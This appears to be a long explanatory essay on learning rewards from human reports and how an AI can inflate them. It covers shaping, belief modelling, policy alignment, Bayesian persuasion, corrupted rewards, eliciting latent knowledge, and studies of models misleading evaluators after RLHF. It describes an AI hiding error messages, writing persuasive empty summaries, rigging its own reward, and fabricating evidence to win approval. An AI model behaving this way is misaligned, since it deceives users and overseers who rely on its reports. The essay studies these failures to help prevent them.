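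Even if the reports cancel, they can speed up learning, because the AI gets guidance long before the deadline. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the AI's initial estimate of how good each situation is. Accurate reports therefore give the AI a good starting point, but it has to unlearn inflated ones by experiencing real failures. The best policy is still the one that repairs the system, but an AI whose training stops after a few deadlines may not have learned it.

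The method depends on someone eventually observing the outcome. If nobody does, setting the final potential to zero gives every policy the same total, −0.30, so the AI learns nothing. Using the last report as the final potential instead would reward inflation again. The user must also give the first report before the AI can influence it, since an AI that first lowered the user's estimate from 0.30 to 0.10 would gain 0.20. And the AI must not be able to postpone the deadline, because the reward it gained from inflated reports isn't deducted until then.

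### What the user wants and what the user expects

For tasks with more than two outcomes, a report combines the user's preferences with their predictions. The user who valued a partial repair at 0.6 and gave it a probability of 0.40 reported 0.54. Another user, with the same 0.30 chance of a full repair, might value a partial one at 0.8, give it a probability of 0.30, and also report 0.54. If the AI found a way to guarantee a partial repair, the first user would gain 0.06 and the second 0.26, but the AI couldn't tell from the report which user it was helping.

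The same ambiguity affects RLHF when users choose between two short recordings of an AI at work. The usual algorithm for fitting a reward model to their choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within each recording. Marklund and Van Roy argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that people also consider what will probably happen next.

In one example, a user wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Recording A has a total penalty of 1 and ends with the robot at the left edge of a grid. Recording B has a total penalty of 2. Users with the same goal can prefer different recordings because they disagree about how the grid works. A user who thinks the left edge is a dead end may prefer B despite its higher penalty, while one who thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer A.

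Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a recording by its bootstrapped return:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here r is the reward for each step, and V is the user's possibly wrong estimate of what will follow from the last state. The algorithm fits r and V together. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together account for all of the user's preferences between recordings, then r expresses the user's real goals. They assume that some reward function describes what the user wants over the long run, and that the user compares recordings by imagining how each would continue under one fixed picture of the future, which doesn't have to be accurate.

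To test the method, they simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the shared goal from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations weighed more heavily in the choices, and faster when both recordings ended in the same state, because the expectations then cancelled. No real person would make 15,000 comparisons for such a simple task. The simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment shows that the algorithm works if the model is right, but not that real people choose this way.

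### Means mistaken for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what happens when an algorithm ignores the user's expectations. If people choose by bootstrapped return but the algorithm assumes they don't, it treats the value of a situation as a reward. When the user compares single steps from the same starting point and data is unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer recordings, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

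Even a small amount of value in the mixture can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues show this in a world with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the AI returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move on.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the AI has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5, because reaching it usually leads to something good. By the learned reward, staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step and completing the cycle earns only about 1.03 per step, so the AI stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. A condition in the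 extended version, which Marklund and colleagues released in 2025, implies that the AI would stay for any learned stepping-stone reward above 0.99, less than 1% of the reward for the goal.

The problem arises when the AI can't return often to high-reward states but can stay in a state where the estimates are high and the actual reward is low. This can happen in the repair task if the developer adds up the reports, because finishing the repair ends the session, while the person can keep giving high reports as long as the repair is almost finished.

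The one real example comes from a 2018 study in which Ibarz and co-authors trained agents to play video games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns that a patient who resists a compulsion for a minute is making progress, so it keeps asking for one-minute exercises and never moves on to the longer ones that would cure the patient. They note that their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state world, and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be the exact blend of reward and value it assumes.

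A developer who asks directly for the chance of success can avoid this mistake because they know the answer is a value. They still have to separate preferences from predictions if they want the AI to use its own, better predictions.

### Modelling what the user believes happened

In the work on choices between recordings, users may be wrong about the future, but they see correctly what the AI has done. A user who has just read a misleading summary is mistaken about what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the developer model what the user believes the AI did, and treat the user's feedback as a response to that belief rather than to what the AI did.

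They describe each episode by its features, which are the things the user cares about, such as whether the system works or whether any data has been lost. Let λ(ξ) be the list of features really present in an episode ξ, and R the worth of each feature to the user. The true worth of the episode is

G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) R_ω

where the sum runs over all the features ω. The user sees only some observation *o*, such as a log or a summary, and forms a belief *b*(*o*) about which features are present. Their feedback is therefore

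G_O(*o*) = Σ *b*_ω(*o*) R_ω

If the developer knows *b*, they can use the feedback to work out R, and then use R to score what really happened.

Suppose the user once watched a repair from start to finish, was certain the system worked, and rated the result 1.0. A working system is therefore worth 1. After the reassuring summary, the user gives a rating of 0.70. If the developer knows that the user now thinks there is a 0.70 chance the system works, that belief explains the whole rating (0.70 × 1), and the developer has no reason to reward the summary itself. The real chance is 0.25, so the action should score 0.25.

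The method can fail to identify R if the user's beliefs never involve some feature. Suppose that one kind of repair silently deletes data, and the user has never suspected it. Their ratings are then consistent with any view about data loss, so the developer can't tell whether that repair is good or bad. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and call the belief model complete when there is none. They prove that a model is complete if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the user has believed in at some point.

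The user's beliefs don't have to be correct for this. The developer could show the user a simulated repair in which data appears to be lost. If the user believes that the system works and the data is gone, and rates the result 0.2, then losing the data is worth 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The developer can apply that figure to real repairs, including those in which the user doesn't notice the loss. Features that always occur together don't need separate figures, because only their combined worth matters.

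Knowing what the user believes is the difficult part. If the developer wrongly assumes that the user saw through the summary and still puts the chance at 0.25, the obvious explanation for the other 0.45 of the rating is that the user likes summaries. The AI would then learn to write more of them. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features the person cares about. They show that a broader model can replace an exact model of those beliefs if it is complete and can represent everything the exact model allows. They suggest building the broader model from a large AI system, whose internal representations might translate into the features people use. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and they call for experiments to develop it.

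### Whose beliefs should the AI act on?

If a developer manages to separate the user's values from their beliefs, the AI could keep the values and replace the beliefs with its own. This may seem an obvious improvement, but Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues against it. Let *U* be the user's values and *e* the evidence that the AI has seen. The AI could choose the action *a* that maximises either of these:

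- the average of *U* according to the AI's beliefs, given that it does *a*
- the average of *U* according to the user's beliefs, given that the AI does *a* when it has seen *e*

Demski calls the first approach value learning and the second policy alignment, which he originally called "policy approval". Policy alignment resembles Kosoy's technique of having the user imagine choosing the AI's program.

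Demski's main example is a disagreement that nobody has time to settle. Suppose that, an hour before the deadline, the AI estimates that reinstalling everything would give the user a 0.80 chance of success, while the user thinks it would almost certainly destroy the system. A value-learning AI would reinstall everything, but an AI that follows policy alignment would not, because the user wouldn't want it to. He accepts that a value-learning AI might have good reasons to involve people in large decisions, but it could still override them if it were confident enough that they were being irrational.

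Demski also doubts that values and beliefs can be separated at all. Someone who ignores a possibility may think it very unlikely, or may not care what happens if it comes true, and their choices would be the same in either case. Policy alignment needs only the combination of values and beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy do recover goals separately, but Demski considers choices alone, while they use more information and an extra assumption. Their users judge recordings that show what happened as well as what the robot did, and their model assumes that the user's rewards depend on states that everyone can see.

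One commenter defends value learning by arguing that if an AI knows the winning lottery numbers but has no time to explain how, it should buy the ticket even though the user would object. Demski replies that this depends on the user's opinion of the AI. A user who trusts its lottery predictions would approve of a policy of buying tickets whenever it is sure, but a user with good reason to distrust them would not want it to act on them. He gives a similar answer to the worry that policy alignment would limit the AI to human ability. The AI could search through far more plans than the user could, or rely on any forecasting method that the user trusts more than their own judgement. He admits, though, that users may be wrong about which methods deserve trust.

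Another commenter, Wei Dai, thinks the answer depends on what probabilities are. If they describe something objective, a more intelligent AI should work out the correct ones. If they express how much a person cares about each possible world, the AI should adopt the user's probabilities. A third commenter suggests a compromise in which the AI acts on its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what the user would approve. In the reinstallation example, this would work only if the user had time to reply and could judge the answer.

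The AI could also explain its plan first. If the explanation changes the user's mind, policy alignment permits the plan. But the AI has then changed the beliefs that determine what it may do, and the commenter who raised the lottery objection calls this "alignment to a thing that I can manipulate". The AI could instead judge each action, including the explanation, by the beliefs the user held beforehand. That would remove the incentive to manipulate the user's beliefs, but another commenter points out that it might also prevent the AI from giving a correct answer that the user would have considered unlikely.

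## Why raising the reports can come apart from improving outcomes

When a user's estimate goes up, the AI may have improved the situation or only the user's impression of it. To separate the two, write the report after the AI takes action *a* as

report(*a*) = V(*a*) + e(*a*)

where V(*a*) is the true value and e(*a*) is the error. An error that is the same for every action does no harm. A user who overestimated everything by 0.20 would report 0.65 after the repair and 0.45 after the empty summary, and the AI would still choose the repair.

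The AI chooses wrongly when the difference in errors is larger than the difference in true values and favors the worse action. The true value of "reassure" is 0.20 lower than that of "repair", but its error is 0.45 larger, so its report is higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.45. This can happen without the AI wishing to deceive anyone, because the training procedure compares only the reports and can't separate the true value from the error in each.

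### Errors in both directions

Users can underestimate an AI's work as well as overestimate it, and both errors affect what the AI learns. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what an AI does. They average each kind of error over everything that a policy might lead to, so that

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

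Suppose one policy is best but another looks better to users. This can happen only if users overestimate the second policy more than the first, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that when training on partial observations leads to the wrong policy, at least one of the two occurs. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to users.

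Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can suppress the error messages. If the log contains nothing about a package, the user can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never tried it. A user who thinks the assistant probably never tried will prefer the empty log to one with an error, so training will reward hiding errors. In simulations, the AI stopped hiding errors once the user was suspicious enough, at exactly the point the theory predicted.

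A user's suspicion can also lead to worse outcomes. In another example, a successful installation adds nothing to the log, and a suspicious user assumes that the assistant skipped the step. The AI learns to print long logs the user doesn't want to read. The same thing could happen in the repair task. Suppose an undocumented repair has a 0.45 chance of success, but the user sees little of the work and reports 0.35. If the AI spends an hour documenting the repair, the chance drops to 0.40 and the user reports 0.40. An AI trained on the reports will choose the documented repair, which makes the user's report accurate but lowers the chance of success by 0.05.

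### Selection and influence

An AI can end up with an inflated report without changing anyone's mind. Suppose it can make the original repair, which the user correctly rates at 0.45, or try one of several other fixes. Each of the others has a true chance of 0.40, but the user's estimate is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low, independently for each fix. The user's estimates are therefore right on average. The AI picks the option with the highest estimate:

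| Other fixes available | How often the AI picks an overrated fix | Average report for its choice | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.488 | 0.413 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.500 | 0.400 |

As the AI considers more options, the user rates its choice more highly, but the actual outcome gets worse. This is a selection effect, since searching many options tends to find the ones that the user happens to overrate. The user would have overrated those options without the AI's influence.

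The error that selection introduces is fairly easy to correct if the engineers' errors are independent. A second engineer who made separate errors would rate the chosen fix at 0.40 on average. A developer who knew how large the errors were could also work out that a fix reported at 0.50 must be overrated.

"Reassure" works by influence, so the action itself creates the error. If asked beforehand whether an empty summary would help the repair, the user would say no. The user overrates the summary only after reading it. A second engineer who read the same summary might make the same mistake.

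A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, shows where the influence enters:

- AI's action → state of the system → test logs → user's belief → report
- AI's action → summary → user's belief → report
- AI's action → input channel → recorded report
- state of the system → success or failure at the deadline

The developer wants the AI to raise the report along the first path, because only that path involves changing the state of the system. But the training procedure receives only a single number, so it reinforces an action that raises the report whichever path the effect took. The reinforced policy then chooses the next actions, which are reinforced in the same way.

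*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses similar diagrams to define a safe way for an AI to learn what to aim for. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable if what the AI learns depends only on facts about its environment, so that its actions can reveal the answer but can't change it. The repair scheme fails this test because the AI's summaries change the reports.

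Selection and influence can also work together. An AI that tries a thousand summaries will tend to find the one that most persuades the user, even if none of them was meant to persuade.

### A user who can't be fooled on average

A serious objection to this is that a user who understood the AI and reasoned correctly would not be misled by an empty summary. If the AI writes the same cheerful summary every time, the summary contains no information, so the user would ignore it, go on looking for faults and report 0.30. The AI would get 0.45 for the repair, so it would learn to repair.

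The argument rests on a property of probability. Let π be the AI's policy and *o* whatever the user sees. If the user knows π and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then

E[P(success | *o*, π)] = P(success | π)

Good news raises the report and bad news lowers it, but the average equals the true chance under that policy, so the AI can raise the average report only by raising the true chance. Lang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a user who knows the exact policy and how the world works, a case they describe as unrealistic. Such a user could give correct feedback without seeing anything, by working out how well the policy does.

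Economists often assume that the target of persuasion understands the speaker's strategy. Little (2023), in an overview of formal models of persuasion, considers only targets who do and who update by Bayes' rule. An AI in training is harder to understand than a speaker with a fixed strategy because its policy changes as it learns, so a user who was right to trust its summaries last month may be wrong to trust them today.

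A wrong model can greatly distort a user's estimate even if the user's arithmetic is perfect. Suppose a sound system passes each of ten independent checks with probability 0.9, an unsound one passes each with probability 0.5, and the user starts with a 0.30 chance that the system is sound. The AI shows the user three checks, all of which passed.

- If the AI picked the checks at random, three passes are (0.9 / 0.5)³ ≈ 5.8 times as likely from a sound system, and the user should report 0.71.
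- If the AI always looks for three passes to show, an unsound system will supply them about 95% of the time. The passes are then almost worthless as evidence, and the user should report 0.31.

A user will report 0.71 if they wrongly believe that the AI randomly picked which checks to show, or if they know how it picks but are too busy to work out what that implies. In both cases, every check the AI showed was real.

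Whether a test raises the average report also depends on the user's starting belief. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who can run a public policy experiment in the hope of making a bureaucrat work harder. In their example, no experiment raises the bureaucrat's average effort if the two start with the same belief, so Alonso and Câmara examine what changes when the starting beliefs differ. In the repair task, suppose the true chance of success is 0.30 and the AI can run a test that settles whether the repair will work. The test brings the average report to 0.30, which is a rise if the user started at 0.20 and a fall if the user started at 0.50. An AI trained on the reports will learn to run the test when the user is too pessimistic and skip it when the user is too optimistic, unless the user learns to be suspicious when no test appears.

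Correct reasoning also doesn't help if the AI tampers with the input channel.

### Winning approval without raising the average

Even a fully rational user who knows the AI's policy can lose out if someone turns the report into a yes-or-no decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the result in full. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones.

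The same numbers fit the repair. Suppose that a repair has a 0.30 chance of working and a manager approves it if the user reports at least 0.50. The AI chooses a test that every working repair passes, along with 3/7 of the faulty ones. Out of 100 repairs:

| | Working | Faulty | User's report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | Approve |
| Fails the test | 0 | 40 | 0 | Reject |

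The AI wins approval 60% of the time. The average report is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, exactly the true chance that a repair works, and every individual report is correct given the evidence. But half of the approved repairs don't work. The manager gains nothing from the test, because decisions based on it are right 70 times out of 100 (30 approvals and 40 rejections), and rejecting everything would also have been right 70 times. With a test that revealed everything, the manager would have made all 100 decisions correctly.

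The AI gains because the manager approves a repair only when the report reaches a threshold. Raising the report from 0.30 to 0.50 wins an approval, but lowering it from 0.30 to 0 doesn't change the decision, because the manager would have rejected the repair at 0.30 too.

A developer who uses the report itself as the AI's reward avoids this problem if the user is rational, since no choice of test changes the average report. Other ways of converting the report into a reward bring back an incentive to control information. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender (here, the AI) does best by revealing everything if its payoff is a convex function of the belief (one that curves upward), and by revealing nothing if it is concave (one that curves downward). If the reward were the square of the report, the AI would average 0.30 with full disclosure and only 0.09 with silence. If it were the square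 root, the AI would average 0.30 with full disclosure and 0.55 with silence.

This result assumes that the AI can't hide or falsify a test once it has seen the outcome. Kamenica (2019) notes that this assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the result still holds if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides what to reveal, provided that the messages are verifiable. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) goes further by letting the sender choose which test result to disclose. The receiver allows for this, and the sender can still bring about the same final beliefs. Senders usually can't do as well if nobody can verify what they say, so the theory fits an AI that produces real test logs better than one that only makes claims. A trained policy may also act as a kind of commitment, since it keeps choosing tests in the same way until someone retrains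 it.

A fixed average is an even weaker protection when the AI is still learning what to aim for. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it gets its reward if the other side wins. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half whether or not it swaps them. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses. Armstrong and colleagues call this process unriggable because the agent can't shift the average of what it learns, but the agent still reverses the intended result.

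### Learning from a corrupted reward

Perhaps a clever enough AI could work out which reports to distrust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show that it can't do so without further assumptions. In their model, each state *s* of the world has a true reward R(*s*) between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

observed reward(*s*) = C_s(R(*s*))

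where the function C_s describes how that state distorts rewards. It covers software bugs, broken sensors, deceived supervisors and hijacked channels alike. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

If any true reward and any distortion are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image that looks identical to the agent. Suppose the reports are 0.45 after the repair and 0.70 after the summary. In the original world the true values are 0.45 and 0.25. In the mirror world they are 0.55 and 0.75, but different distortions produce the same two reports. Because the agent sees the same reports in both worlds, it must act the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 whichever action it takes, so switching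 actions to raise its reward in one world lowers its reward in the other by the same amount.

As Everitt and colleagues note, this is unsurprising because unlimited distortion leaves no connection between the observed and true rewards. Their next theorem is more troubling because it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Under these assumptions, they construct a set of possible worlds in which an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.90 of a possible 1 at every step.

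An agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best, but everything it has seen is also consistent with that state's reward being corrupt. It can't find out, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. Treating a user's reports as evidence has the same weakness if the user rates reassurance only while feeling reassured.

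Everitt and colleagues report that some researchers argued that an agent which treats human behaviour as evidence has no incentive to corrupt that evidence, while others thought it as vulnerable as any other agent. In their example, whenever a robot is in one particular state, it sees a person apparently choosing to stay there. Either the person likes that state or the robot misperceives the person's actions while in it, and both explanations predict the same observations. If the robot considers a faulty sensor less likely, it stays there permanently, even if the person would rather be somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues add that such cases have to be more contrived than the equivalent ones for ordinary reinforcement learning, so agents of this kind may be less vulnerable.

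The agent can avoid this problem by learning about a state from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose at most *q* states distort what the agent observes. It can learn a state's true reward by observing that reward from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, five observations are enough, because at most two can be wrong and the other three must agree. For the repair, this could mean asking the user to judge empty summaries in general before reading one.

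This works only if the distortion comes from the situation in which someone gives a judgement, not from the thing they are judging. It would not help with a user who is wrong about data loss in every situation, or with five engineers who have all read the same persuasive summary. Where richer feedback is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the high-scoring options instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

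### Saying what is true or what the user will believe

If an AI has better information about the repair than the user does, the user could ask it whether the repair will hold, but getting a truthful answer is difficult. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem of training an AI to report the information it has, even when people can't check it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. A planner uses the model to find actions that lead to good-looking footage, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The footage doesn't show the tampering, even though the model takes it into account in its predictions.

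Suppose a developer trains an AI to answer "Will this repair hold?" and rewards the answers that an evaluator judges correct. The AI could earn high rewards in at least two ways. It could give its own best estimate, or it could predict what the evaluator will conclude and say that. The two answers are the same when the evaluator is right, but they differ when a fault is too subtle for the evaluator to notice, which is when the user most needs the AI's help.

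*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states this as a formal result. It defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if the AI considers it the most probable. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. If an AI is sufficiently capable and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answer is also the truthful one, so rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. But the developer can only reward answers that the evaluator believes are true.

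The paper has one theorem for evaluators who make mistakes during training and another for those who don't. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that performs optimally in training will be dishonest. For example, if the evaluator wrongly approves ten repairs in 100 training questions because their documentation looks professional, an honest AI that spots all ten faults gets 90 rewards, while one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts gets 100. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an AI that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

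If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both AIs get 100 rewards. Under the second theorem, training may then produce either one if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training set and the training procedure doesn't favor one equally capable AI over another. Correct feedback alone therefore can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't give the probability of ending up with a dishonest AI.

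The theorem about mistakes in training holds for almost all environments in which the AI makes a single decision, the best decision depends on circumstances, and the AI's answer affects nothing else that bears on its reward. That last condition excludes persuasion, since a persuasive answer would change the evaluator's verdict. An AI can therefore learn to repeat the evaluator's errors without influencing the evaluator. The theorem about perfect training feedback doesn't rely on these conditions. Both theorems assume that the AI and the developer divide the world into the same variables and understand the questions in the same way, which may be optimistic for a very advanced AI. They also concern plain answers such as "it will hold", rather than probabilities.

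The result does not rule out training methods that do more than reward behaviour. A developer might use interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, to favour an AI that reports its own estimate over one that predicts the evaluator's judgement. Some researchers have proposed systems that would be honest by design. A developer could also try to make the evaluator reliable in more situations, but the theorem would still apply if any situations where it is unreliable remained outside training. Using an AI's internal workings as feedback would require a way to identify its beliefs in them, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that philosophers still disagree about what it would mean for an AI to have beliefs.

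## What experiments and deployed systems show about inflated reports

An AI can inflate a user's reports only if some message would raise them without improving the outcome. Experiments with real people show that such messages exist and are easy to write. There is less evidence that training leads an AI to find such messages. That evidence comes from a disputed study with human evaluators, experiments with simulated users, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

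### How far text can move a report

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's internal probability for that answer. The questions were trivia and multiple-choice exam questions with known answers.

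To test whether the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored about 0.6. On the exam questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

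A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some responses had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A model could therefore raise people's estimates just by writing more, much as the empty summary does in the repair example.

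The model's stated confidence also strongly affected participants' estimates, so an honest AI could make such reports more accurate by matching its wording to its internal probability. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the two matched, participants' estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers more reliably. However, the researchers selected these cases afterwards and did not test matched explanations on a new group.

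A conversation gives an AI more chances to persuade someone than a single explanation does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, talking with an AI raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3. In the fourth experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

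The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, against the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

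Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. That fading would not protect a developer who collects a report soon after the AI's message, because training would use the report before the effect wore off.

The researchers instructed these AIs to persuade and did not train them on the participants' ratings, so the results are not evidence that training on reports would teach an AI to use its ability to persuade. There is also no correct level of agreement with a policy to compare the ratings with, so some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to good arguments.

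### Evaluators who approve more but judge worse

To test whether training has this effect, researchers need to compare people's judgements with the truth before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 45 human evaluators and two tasks. In the story task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

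The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. They rated their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval.

The training used automatic substitutes for human judgement rather than these reports. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on the preferences of people comparing chatbots on a public website. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

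| | Stories, reward from judgements of similar answers | Stories, reward from general chatbot preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Incorrect outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was inflation. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward errors on harder questions can't explain that result.

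The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The model trained on the story task invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

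The study also collected stated confidence, but the payments make those reports hard to interpret. A programming evaluator earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 for a correct one at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and reporting 50% always earned $2. An evaluator who was 60% sure that a program worked would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty (0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1), but only $3.20 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the payments are not a proper scoring rule and warn against reading the answers as true probabilities.

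### A failed replication

Later work has cast doubt on how well the experiment represents ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to at most 482. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the shortened ones. The reward models never saw the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

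The model had so little information that it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study.

They then repaired the story experiment whose reward model was based on general preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read long texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original experiment, it had stayed at around 50%.

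The cause of the original result remains unclear. Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but does not fully explain the original result. In their summary, they nonetheless attribute that result entirely to missing information, which goes further than this check supports.

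They did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators or rerun the other story experiment. They also did not repeat the training for the programming task, but found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that many companies also have to cut long texts because they lack the computing power to train on them. They also defend withholding the story from the reward model that imitated judgements of similar answers, saying that real evaluators rarely have time to check a long document for every answer. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its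 set-up as standard practice.

The finding that evaluators approved more wrong outputs from those trained models is still valid, but it no longer supports the claim that a normal training process would mislead people to the same extent. The dispute is also relevant to how much a user should see, because a user who reads only the AI's summary, and never the test logs, is in much the same position as the reward model that scored arguments without access to the story.

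### Targeting the users who are easiest to mislead

Training an AI on reports from its own users creates a risk that is smaller with paid evaluators, because the AI can learn about a user during a conversation and adapt to them, but it usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains on users' ratings, with all users simulated by other language models.

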